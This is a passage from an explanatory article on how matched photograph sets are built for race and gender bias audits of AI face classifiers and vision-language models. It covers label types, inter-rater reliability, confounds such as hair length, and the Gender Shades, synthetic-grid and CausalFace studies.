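# How photograph sets are built for race and gender comparisons in AI bias audits, and how far their labels can be trusted

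## What a controlled photograph comparison is and what its labels mean

An AI bias audit tests whether a system treats some groups of people differently from others. If the system works on pictures, the auditor needs an audit set, which is a collection of pictures assembled to measure whether the output differs between the groups. Some of these systems are classifiers, which sort a face into a category such as "female". Others are vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and either compare them or answer in text. In a typical test, the auditor gives a vision-language model photographs of people at work, asks it to estimate each person's salary, and checks whether the estimate is lower for a Black woman than for a white man in the same office.

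Two photographs from the web cannot show whether a model's salary guesses depend on gender. If the model guesses $60,000 for the woman and $90,000 for the man, he may also be wearing a suit and look fifty, while she wears a cardigan and looks thirty, and either difference could account for some of the $30,000. Using a thousand pairs would average out accidents such as a bad camera, but not differences that run the same way across the whole web, such as age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women look younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. On the film database IMDb, where real ages are public, female celebrities were 6.5 years younger on average. Men also look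 older than women more often in better-paid occupations, though that correlation is weak (0.11). A model that ignored gender and simply guessed higher salaries for older faces could therefore still appear biased against women when tested on photographs from the web.

A feature like this, which differs between the groups and may itself change the model's output, is a confound. Comparing groups in pictures as the auditor found them is an observational comparison. In a matched comparison the auditor makes or chooses pictures that differ in race or gender and in as little else as possible, much as résumé audits send out one résumé under different names. The gain is easy to write down. If the guess depends on the face and on everything else in the picture, then to a first approximation

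$$\text{gap in found photographs} = \text{effect of the face} + \text{average effect of everything else that differs}$$

and in a perfectly matched pair the last term is zero. (The effect of a face may itself vary with the scene, which is why auditors use many scenes.)

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue for matching in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They accept that observational comparisons give useful information about how a system performs on the population pictured, but doubt that the results apply to other populations or show cause and effect when traits are correlated, as hair length and skin colour are in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark's portraits of politicians.

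### Four ways to get a matched set

An auditor can choose, photograph, generate or edit.

- Choosing means searching an existing collection for photographs that resemble each other in everything but race or gender. The main cost is that suitable pictures run out: when Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had workers label 15,762 photographs from COCO, a standard research collection of everyday scenes, only 226 came out as pictures of darker-skinned women.
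- Photographing volunteers lets the auditor fix the light and the backdrop, and also ask people how they identify. It costs money and requires consent, and two volunteers still differ in much besides race, so the match holds only on average.
- Generating means having an image generator (a model that produces pictures from random numbers, from a text prompt or from another picture) make the faces or whole scenes. This is cheap and raises fewer legal problems, but the generator brings along its own associations between race, gender and everything else.
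- Editing starts from a real photograph and changes only the face. The main cost is spillover, since the edit may alter more than the auditor requested.

The last of these fits the opening question most directly. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 48 photographs of people in six occupations and used an image model to produce ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders. These versions are counterfactual images, which show the same person as another race or gender. The setting stayed the same, but the vision-language models' salary guesses still changed with the face.

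Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, review the argument that two people can't be identical except for race, because race shapes schooling, neighbourhood, work and much else. Somebody who had been of another race since birth would probably not be standing in the same office in the same jacket. This seems right as an objection to claims that a matched comparison measures "the effect of race". It matters less for an audit of a model that receives only a picture, because the auditor only needs to measure the effect of appearance. Hanna and colleagues also mention a reply that suits photographs well, Sen and Wasow's account of race as a "bundle of sticks", some of which a researcher can change while leaving the others alone. Editing a face changes facial appearance, so the auditor should claim to have measured only the effect of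 that change.

### Who decides what the picture shows

Every comparison of this kind depends on deciding which pictures show a Black woman. The four common ways of deciding can lead to different labels for the same face.

A hypothetical volunteer, Ana, ticks "Black" on the studio's form. This is her self-reported label, which records the race, ancestry, gender or pronouns that the person in the picture stated. Strangers who see only her portrait mostly answer "Latina", which is the perceived label, the one human viewers assign. The auditor then feeds the portrait to an image generator and requests a South Asian version. The edit is too faint for viewers to notice, but the new picture's intended label is still "South Asian", because an intended label records the request made in the prompt or edit. Lastly, a trained model classifies the edited portrait as "Middle Eastern", which is the classifier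 label, so all four labels differ without any clerical error.

The confusions in Ana's contrived case also occur in practice. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled the same 648 images, and the pairs of groups they disagreed over more often included Black and Latino, and Middle Eastern and South Asian.

Which label an auditor should use depends on the question. Hanna and colleagues treat race as several variables, each suited to studying different outcomes. The race people tick on a form suits questions about how those who identify with a group fare, and the examples in their table include disease rates and demographic change. The race others take a person to be suits questions about discrimination, and a judgement from appearance alone suits racial profiling in particular. By that standard, the salary question calls for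 perceived labels, because the model is given Ana's photograph and not the race she ticked on a form. A hospital that wants to know whether a system fails more often for patients who call themselves Black needs labels reported by the patients.

Intended labels are enough to test whether the auditor's request changed the output. They can't be used to measure how a person seen as South Asian is treated until viewers confirm that they see a South Asian person. Wholly generated faces have no self-reported labels either. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias*, point out that generated people have no inherent gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers interpret as social markers, and *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) calls it impossible to attribute a "true" race or gender to such images. Balakrishnan and colleagues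 compare the situation to the Venus de Milo, which onlookers readily call female even though the statue is not a person.

Classifier labels are used to count people in image sets too large to label by hand. Girrbach and colleagues used them for almost 200 million detected people. Such a label is best read as an estimate of perceived race or gender, and sometimes a very indirect one. Their race classifier, for example, was trained on pictures that three other AI models had labeled the same way.

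Datasets often do not record the source of their labels. In the field's best-known dispute, ProPublica journalists used data from Broward County, Florida, to argue that a risk score for criminal defendants was biased. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned the defendants' race. Some researchers now indicate the source in the label's name. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses "observed race" for the labels in FairFace, a large face collection, because annotators assigned them by looking at the photographs.

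### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how closely repeated labellings of the same face agree, and validity is how well a label or score measures what its users say it measures. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) summarize the two with questions borrowed from political science, "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?", and add that validity is always a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes them by type of error, with random error making a measurement unreliable and systematic error making it invalid.

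The usual statistic for reliability between two labellers is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of faces on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two labellers sort 100 faces into "Black" and "white". Both answer "Black" for 40 faces and "white" for another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, and each labeller answers "Black" for ten of those. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each labeller used each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

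Raw agreement overstates how reliable the labels are when most faces in a set get the same one. Suppose most faces look white, and the viewers agree on "white" for 85 faces and "Black" for 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each viewer answering "white" for five of them. Observed agreement rises to 0.90, but each viewer answered "white" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

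For real photographs, Girrbach and colleagues report a kappa of 0.654 between their two human labellers of race and ethnicity, and an average of 0.638 between the humans and the classifier. Agreement between the classifier and the humans was therefore about as high as agreement between the humans. The researchers warn that their two labellers agreed more than labellers in other studies because the images were chosen by the classifier's labels.

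A high kappa does not make a label valid. Suppose 50 of 100 people describe themselves as women and 50 as men, and ten of the women have short hair and ten of the men have long hair. Two viewers who label gender by hair length alone will agree on every face, for a kappa of 1, but their labels will contradict 20 people's self-reports. Even as labels of perceived gender, theirs are accurate only to the extent that the two viewers judge faces as most people would.

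In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) trained four classifiers, each on the race labels of a different face collection, and had all four label people from eight ethnic groups. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was near perfect for Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but only 0.58 for Ethiopians and 0.35 for the Baloch of western South Asia. Khan and Fu conclude that the collections share stereotypes of what an Asian or a white person looks like, and that the high scores partly reflect faces that fit those stereotypes. The samples are small (27 to 49 faces per group, gathered by hand from the web), so the exact figures deserve little weight, but very high agreement may still mean only that a set left out the faces that are hard to label.

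### Where confounds come from

Some confounds come from the photographs themselves. In COCO, Zhao and colleagues found lighter-skinned people more often among furniture and indoor objects, and darker-skinned people more often outdoors and with vehicles. An auditor could watch for these, but other confounds are much harder to spot. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reduced each COCO photograph to three numbers, its average red, green and blue, and trained a simple classifier to tell pictures of women from pictures of men. It scored 58% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. Meister and colleagues suspect that grass is part of the reason, since many of the men are on sports fields. When they covered the person with a rectangle and left only the background visible, a stronger classifier reached 70.8%. No checklist is likely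 to catch every such confound, which is the best argument for making both pictures of a pair from one photograph.

That remedy introduces confounds from the generator. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) shows that the image generator Stable Diffusion associates cleaners, janitors and security guards with Black people, and doctors, lawyers and professors with white people. An auditor who changes one word of a prompt from "white" to "Black" may therefore also get different clothes and a different room. The same paper found that the generator makes people of any given race resemble one another, so fifty generated faces may provide much less information than photographs of fifty volunteers. Editing faces causes similar but smaller problems. Chen and colleagues list shifts in apparent age and expression, and slight changes to hair, collar and background.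 Balakrishnan and colleagues have people rate the finished pictures on hair length, age and other features, then adjust for the remaining differences.

Labelling can add confounds even when the photographs are unedited. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, blended faces in 13 steps from white to Black and dressed them in either business or janitor's clothes. In the first experiment, the janitor's clothes raised the odds of the answer "Black" by roughly a fifth. This effect was very small compared with the effect of the face, but it grew as the face became more ambiguous. If an auditor sorts found photographs by perceived race, some ambiguous faces will therefore end up in the Black group because of their clothes. If the model also guesses low salaries for people in work clothes, the audit will report part of that clothing effect as a racial gap.

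Discarding disputed faces does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about gender most often when the person was a child, had a partly hidden face or did not fit a stereotype, such as a woman with short hair. They set these cases aside as having no consensus. Such cases made up only 2.2% of the people in their data, but dropping them removes some women with short hair, so hair length differs more between the gender groups than it did before labelling.

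## The Pilot Parliaments photographs and the synthetic grids that disagreed with them

Hair length is also central to a disagreement about the best-known audit of face classifiers. In 2018 that audit reported that commercial systems got the gender of dark-skinned women wrong far more often than anyone else's. Two years later another team generated synthetic faces, varied their skin colour while trying to keep everything else fixed, and reported that skin colour made almost no difference. The results conflict less than they seem to once we account for what each team compared and who labelled the pictures.

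### Six parliaments

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in spring 2017. They needed a new audit set because existing sets contained so few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% in Adience, a common test set for gender classification. A system could misclassify all of these women and still score above 90% on either set.

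The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark consists of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, and their portraits were already on government websites under permissive licences. All six parliaments ranked high for gender parity, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The set is 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

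Because the countries were chosen this way, skin colour and continent nearly coincide in the set. Darker skin was recorded for 86% of the African members, and lighter skin for 97% of the European members. By the paper's percentages, the African half contains about 27 lighter-skinned women and the European half about eight darker-skinned women. Comparing darker-skinned with lighter-skinned women in this set is therefore nearly the same as comparing African with Nordic women, who may also differ in hairstyle, face shape, makeup and the habits of the parliament's photographer.

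Three annotators, including both authors, labelled each person's gender and skin type. For skin they used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. For gender they used the person's name, any title such as "Mr" or "Ms", and the photograph. The gender labels are therefore perceived, but they rest on more than the face. A woman whom strangers would take for a man from her portrait is still labelled a woman, and a classifier given only the portrait is wrong if it outputs "male". The grid study handled such faces differently.

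The share of each group that each system assigned to the wrong gender was as follows.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would normally mean the share of "female" answers that were wrong. Its figures only fit together if the error rate is the share of women whom the system called men.)

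The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniformly posed than the African ones, so picture quality could have produced the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose parliament had 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. The systems still misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of darker-skinned women, and none misclassified any lighter-skinned women. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but a system with a true error rate of 25% for them would get all 27 right less than once in 2,000 attempts. Differences between the six parliaments' photographs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The comparison doesn't rule out hair or face shape, and Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be fully responsible, since it could go together with facial geometry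 or ways of displaying gender that were rare in the training data.

### What later audits found

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the portraits through the three services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Since the portraits were the same, at least that much of the original error came from the classifiers rather than from unavoidable difficulty in the pictures. Two services that the first audit had left out did worse. Amazon's misclassified 31.37% of the darker-skinned women, and the one from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.50%. In a blog post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, called the paper misleading and its conclusions false.

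The original percentages describe the three services as they were in 2017. IBM no longer makes face analysis software, and Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire features that infer gender from a face. The photographs are no longer available from their original source. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European data protection law now covers many of them, so the organisation, which Buolamwini founded, releases only the answers that the services gave in 2017. These answers are enough to recompute the error rates, but not to check how long each woman's hair was.

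*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in pictures of 6,579 cricketers. The pictures came from a sports website, and the gender labels came from the site's player pages. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Face++'s systems classified men's gender correctly at least 98.8% of the time in every region. Amazon's error rate was 4.6% for women from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, and 17.9% for women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Microsoft's rates for the same two groups were 3.7% and 11.7%, and Face++'s were 10.3% and 38.8%.

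This too is an observational comparison. Hair, makeup and photographic style may differ between the two groups of countries, and country is only a rough stand-in for skin colour. Jaiswal and colleagues also converted the pictures to black and white, which hardly changed overall accuracy. A black-and-white photograph still shows how light or dark someone's skin is, though they describe the conversion as removing skin tone. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence about skin either way.

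### Changing the skin in real portraits

A more direct test is to take one portrait and change only the skin tone. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) did this at IBM Research in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. The benchmark's terms of use prevented them from using the original set, so they rebuilt it from the same six parliaments and labelled the 1,204 portraits as dark-skinned or light-skinned themselves. IBM's classifier, Watson, had improved by the time they tested it in August 2018, but it still correctly identified the gender of only 82.5% of the dark-skinned women, compared with 98.5% of the light-skinned women.

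They stored each pixel as one number for brightness and two for hue. In these portraits, light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness, so they could edit a face in two ways. The simpler method added the same amount of brightness to every skin pixel. The other adjusted the distribution of skin brightness to match another person's portrait, which took much longer but looked more natural.

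Watson gives each face a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning "male" and 0.5 as the dividing line. When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women, 86.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1 with the simple edit, and 76.6% with the natural-looking one. When they darkened the skin of the light-skinned women, the figures were 96.3% and 92.1%. Lightening corrected Watson's classification of only five of the 212 dark-skinned women with the simple edit, and nine with the natural-looking one. The researchers conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

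That is slightly too strong, because a small effect fits the figures better than no effect. Nine women out of 212 is a small share, but at 82.5% accuracy Watson had misclassified only about 37 of them, so lightening the skin corrected up to a quarter of the errors. The net effect could be smaller, because the paper doesn't report how many women moved the other way. With the natural-looking edit, the average score also shifted towards "female", by between 0.003 and 0.071. Still, roughly three quarters of the misclassified women stayed misclassified with lighter skin, so something else must explain most of the gap.

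Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the dark-skinned women whom Watson misclassified as men had short hair. To see whether hair length might explain the errors, they sorted all the women by hair length. Watson correctly classified 75% of the dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% for light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%.

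They then trained new classifiers on portraits cropped so tightly that no hair was left. One correctly classified 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women, and another, built on a newer network, correctly classified roughly 82% and 98%. The gap remained without hair, so hair can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also conclude that hair length doesn't drive the gap, but this doesn't follow, because a classifier that receives no hair has to rely on other features, and its errors can't show how much Watson relied on hair. They suggest that the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the makeup on them, may explain the gap, because another classifier they trained could recognise women from little more than those areas.

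The researchers could not lengthen a woman's hair in a photograph while keeping everything else the same, because the editing tools of 2018 produced unconvincing results. They expected the tools to do worst on the hairstyles of underrepresented ethnic groups.

### Building the grids

Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided the problem by generating faces instead of using photographs. They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a long list of numbers into a face, with similar lists producing similar faces. Shifting the numbers in some direction should make the hair longer, and shifting them in another should make the skin darker. Most of the work was finding these directions and checking their effects.

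They began by generating 5,000 random faces and paying crowdworkers to rate them for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake they looked. Five people rated every face on every scale. For each attribute, such as hair length, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the rating from the face's numbers. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of numbers, the model computes a score

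$$s_{\text{hair}}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{n}_{\text{hair}} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b_{\text{hair}}$$

and $\mathbf{n}_{\text{hair}}$ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. They used human ratings instead of an existing classifier's labels because a classifier that confuses short hair with masculinity would have passed its confusion on to the directions.

The raw directions still overlap. Women in the generator's training photographs tend to have longer hair than men, so moving along the hair direction also changes apparent gender, and early faces did look more masculine as their hair got shorter. The remedy is to make each direction orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the other attributes' directions. With only two attributes, and with $\mathbf{n}_{\text{gender}}$ scaled to length one, this means subtracting the shared part:

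$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{hair}} = \mathbf{n}_{\text{hair}} - (\mathbf{n}_{\text{hair}} \cdot \mathbf{n}_{\text{gender}})\,\mathbf{n}_{\text{gender}}$$

Suppose a face were described by only two numbers, with a gender direction of (1, 0) and a hair direction of (0.6, 0.8). Adding the hair direction to a face would raise its gender score by 0.6. Subtracting the shared part from the hair direction leaves (0, 0.8), and adding that changes the hair score but not the gender score. This guarantees only that the linear model's gender score stays the same, not that people will see the face's gender as unchanged.

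To make a grid (the paper calls it a "transect"), the researchers took a random face and adjusted it so that the models for skin, hair and gender all gave a neutral score. They then generated every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Each grid had eight faces, and they built 1,000 grids.

Crowdworkers then rated all 8,000 new faces on the same scales. The two rounds produced about 520,000 ratings, took roughly ten hours, and cost a little over $6,000, at 1.2 cents per rating. The second round mattered because the generator did not always produce the face the researchers requested. In one grid, a face intended to be female looked male to the raters. In such cases the researchers replaced the intended label with the perceived one, so an "error" in this study means that a classifier disagreed with the human raters.

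Lastly, they removed faces that raters thought were probably fake, faces whose gender or skin colour fell in the middle of the scale, and faces with in-between hair. This left 5,713 of the 8,000 images, or 5,335 after they also excluded children and teenagers to match the parliamentarians. Many grids must have lost some of their eight faces, so the analysis compares groups of images across the whole set instead of comparing each face with its own variants.

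### From error rates to causes

Let $e^i$ be 1 if the classifier gets image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let $x_j^i$ be 1 if the image has attribute $j$, for example dark skin. The error rate among images with the attribute ($s = 1$) or without it ($s = 0$) is

$$E_j^s = \frac{\sum_i e^i \, \mathbb{1}(x_j^i = s)}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(x_j^i = s)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts an image if the condition in brackets holds. The group difference is $E_j^1 - E_j^0$. Any audit can compute this, and it is what *Gender Shades* reports. In a perfectly matched set it is also an estimate of the attribute's causal effect, meaning the average change in error if one changed the attribute in every image and left the rest alone.

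The grids were not perfectly matched, so Balakrishnan and colleagues adjusted for whatever differences the raters had recorded. The simplest version is a linear regression:

$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j^i + \epsilon^i$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, $\epsilon^i$ is noise, and $\beta_j$ is the change in error associated with attribute $j$ when the other attributes stay the same. The paper gives three conditions for interpreting $\beta_j$ as a causal effect.

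1. A linear model has to fit reasonably well. If short hair raises errors for women but not for men, a single coefficient for short hair describes neither.
2. The model has to include every relevant attribute. One that nobody rated can distort the coefficients of those that it accompanies.
3. The model must leave out anything that the attribute itself influences. If darkening the skin also changed the makeup, and makeup was in the model, the makeup coefficient would absorb part of the effect of skin.

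Because an error rate can't go below 0 or above 1, the researchers actually used logistic regression, in which $\beta_j$ is a change in the logarithm of the odds of an error. For example, an increase in the error rate from 5% to 20% raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.25, which gives a coefficient of about 1.56.

They tested two classifiers that they had trained themselves, one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace. On the team's own copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the grids, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on error, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Error rates were higher for women with short hair than for those with longer hair, but about the same for light-skinned and dark-skinned women whose hair was equally long. In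 the related field of face recognition, *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also identifies hairstyle as one of the main reasons for lower accuracy on women.

Part of the gender gap in errors may come from the choice of cut-off rather than from how well the classifiers tell women from men. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, most of the errors were on women, but total error was lowest at 0.8. The third condition is also doubtful, because beards and makeup are correlated with gender in the grids and the model includes both. The gender coefficient therefore compares men and women with the same makeup and the same amount of beard, a narrower comparison than most people would have in mind.

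### How hair can look like skin colour

An invented example makes it easier to see how both studies could be right. Suppose a classifier misjudges 20% of women with short hair and 5% of women with long hair, whatever their skin colour. Suppose also that 80% of the dark-skinned women in an audit set have short hair, but only 20% of the light-skinned women. The error rates are then

$$\text{dark-skinned women: } 0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 17\%$$

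$$\text{light-skinned women: } 0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 8\%$$

Two auditors can analyse the same pictures without error and reach different results. One who groups them by skin colour finds a gap of nine percentage points, while one who holds hair constant finds no effect of skin colour and a 15-point effect of short hair.

The auditor with found photographs could discover the same thing by splitting the women by hair length, if there were enough of them. But of 100 light-skinned women, only 20 would have short hair, and the classifier would misjudge about four of those. Two more or two fewer errors would change the error rate from 20% to 30% or 10%. Balakrishnan and colleagues had this problem with the photographs of parliamentarians, where they found very few long-haired men and almost no light-skinned women with short hair. An image generator can produce as many faces of either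 kind as the auditor wants.

The 15-point effect, unlike the nine-point gap, also applies to other populations. If half the women in another country have short hair, the predicted error rate there is 12.5%.

In the real figures hair explains less. Muthukumar and colleagues' results imply error rates for Watson of 25% and 8% for dark-skinned women with short and long hair, and 10% and 0.5% for light-skinned women. Weighted by how common short hair was in each group, that gives about 20% and 5%, a gap of about 15 points. If the dark-skinned women had worn their hair short as seldom as the light-skinned women did, their error rate would have been 0.46 × 25% + 0.54 × 8%, or about 16%, and the gap would still have been about 11 points. Differences in hair length would then account for less than a third of the gap. (The weighted averages don't quite match the overall accuracies in the paper, so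 only the rough size means much.)

One reason to doubt even this estimate is that the two teams evidently defined short hair differently. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of the light-skinned women as short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none in a set built to reproduce the same benchmark. The first team used two categories and the second used five levels, so they may well have classified a bob differently. If "short" covers everything from a shaved head to chin-length hair, and the dark-skinned women had the shorter cuts within that range, hair explains more of the gap than the calculation suggests.

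### What else changed in the grids

When the researchers lengthened a man's hair, the generator sometimes added a beard they hadn't requested, probably because long-haired men in its training photographs often have one. Longer hair did not cause more errors on men, possibly because the beards offset its tendency to make classifiers label a face female. The raters had scored facial hair, so the regression could account for the beards.

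It could not do the same for earrings. The generator tended to add them when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, and the researchers noticed only after the rating was finished. This may be a more serious problem than the beards, because the earrings could have hidden a real effect of skin colour in the group that had the highest error rate in the parliamentary portraits. A classifier that has learned to associate earrings with women would do better on these dark-skinned women than on the same faces without earrings. The paper mentions that earrings might help classifiers on this group but does not estimate by how much. The researchers could have adjusted for them by having the existing images rated again for earrings only.

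The raters also did not score the shape of noses, lips or cheekbones, which are among the features that Muthukumar and colleagues suspected. If these stayed the same while the skin got darker, the grids tested skin colour alone, and many of the dark-skinned women in them may look rather unlike the members of the Senegalese parliament, because StyleGAN2 tends to produce white-looking faces unless someone steers it away from them. If they changed along with the skin, the test covered more than colour, but nobody knows how much more. Either way, finding a negligible effect of skin colour does not show that race has a negligible effect.

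The two studies also label gender differently, so they count different things as mistakes. In the parliamentary set, the labels come from each person's name and title, regardless of how they look in the portrait. In the grids, the labels come from what most viewers took each face to be, and the researchers dropped the faces over which viewers wavered. An error that a classifier shares with ordinary viewers therefore cannot show up in the grids. For example, if people, too, are quicker to take a short-haired woman for a man when she is dark-skinned, the grids would miss that bias in a classifier.

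Later evidence points to a small effect of skin colour after all. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) reports that lightening synthetic faces made gender classification less accurate, because the models were more likely to classify light-skinned people as female. Watson's scores had moved in the same direction. A regression with a single skin coefficient for both genders can easily miss this effect, because lighter skin would reduce errors on women and increase errors on men, and the two could cancel out. Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared light and dark skin separately within groups such as long-haired women and saw no consistent pattern, so any effect in their two classifiers was probably small, but that is no reason to expect the same of other classifiers.

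They tested no commercial system. All four authors list Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, and Amazon's classifier had done worst on darker-skinned women in the 2018 follow-up, so readers may reasonably wonder about the omission. The paper explains that companies can change their products without notice, whereas anyone can retrain the two research classifiers, and that these showed similar biases on the parliamentary portraits. This is a good argument for the method but a weaker one for extending the result to Amazon, Microsoft or IBM, because two classifiers can make the same errors for different reasons. It was possible to test commercial services with synthetic faces. *Gender Slopes* (2020) tested Google's, Amazon's, IBM's and Clarifai's this way, though it examined the labels they attach to pictures, such as occupations, and not their gender classification. CausalFace, a later synthetic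 set described in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), applies the approach to face recognition.

### Explaining a gap and closing it

Even a flawless set of grids would not invalidate the finding of *Gender Shades*. In the invented example, the classifier calls 17% of the dark-skinned women men, but only 8% of the light-skinned women. This gap exists even though the classifier never used skin colour and does just as badly on light-skinned women with short hair. Anyone deciding whether to install such a system in a country where most women have dark skin and short hair needs to know the 17% error rate.

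The grids are more useful than the parliamentary photographs for repairing the classifier. The parliamentary results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, more children, and perhaps more elderly people. In the invented example, a developer who added only dark-skinned women with long hair would be working on cases where the error rate was already 5%. Lowering the error rate for short hair to 5% would leave both groups of women at 5%.

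## CausalFace: one synthetic face varied by race, gender, smile, light and pose

Groups of photographs can differ in smiling as well as hair. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* found that women had slightly bigger smiles than men in pictures of happy faces, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Among the business leaders in *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs' smiles with corporate performance*, the women's smiles were about twice as intense as the men's, though the sample had 396 men and only 13 women. Smiling is therefore a likely confound when an audit compares how friendly a model judges women and men to be.

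The most widely used collections of face photographs don't record expressions. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about the personalities of people in 5,010 photographs. It sampled the photographs to represent each race, gender, age group and skin tone equally, but people in some groups may still smile more than people in others.

Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Guha Balakrishnan dealt with this problem in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* by generating faces whose expression, age, lighting and pose vary in the same way for every group. They didn't name the set, but a later team that used it to study social judgements called it CausalFace. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) reused it in *Bias at the End of the Score* to audit models that rate generated pictures.

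### From 100 seeds to 10,200 faces

Like the grid team, Liang and colleagues looked for directions in the generator's numbers that change a face's apparent race or gender. They generated 100,000 random faces and labeled them with a classifier released with FairFace, instead of paying people to rate them. They then trained one simple model to separate men from women, and three more that each separate one group (Black, East Asian or white) from the rest. Using a classifier is much cheaper, but its mistakes can end up in the directions, a risk the grid team had paid raters to avoid.

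CausalFace is built from 100 random faces, called "seeds". Each seed has six versions, or prototypes: a man and a woman of each of the three races, as similar as possible in everything else. The seeds come from an initial pool of 1,000 faces. A human annotator helped choose 300 whose prototypes looked realistic and matched the intended race and gender, and an algorithm then picked the 100 with the most varied face shapes.

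The researchers then changed one thing at a time. For each prototype they made four more head angles (up to 30 degrees to either side), four lighting directions, four steps of age and four steps from frown to broad smile. With the prototype itself, that gives

$$100 \times 6 \times (1 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 10{,}200 \text{ faces}$$

Nine people per attribute rated the faces for skin colour, gender, age, expression and how fake they looked. The ratings followed the intended changes in every group, and people judged more than 70% of the pictures to be probably or certainly real. Nobody rated pose or lighting, because the researchers considered their control over these precise enough.

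The survey asked people to rate skin colour, on a scale from light to black, but not race. The paper treats these ratings as a check on race, but they can't confirm that viewers see the East Asian faces as East Asian. The race labels therefore record the race each face was meant to show, and the only direct check on them that the paper describes is the annotator's selection of the seeds.

### Deciding whether two synthetic faces show the same person

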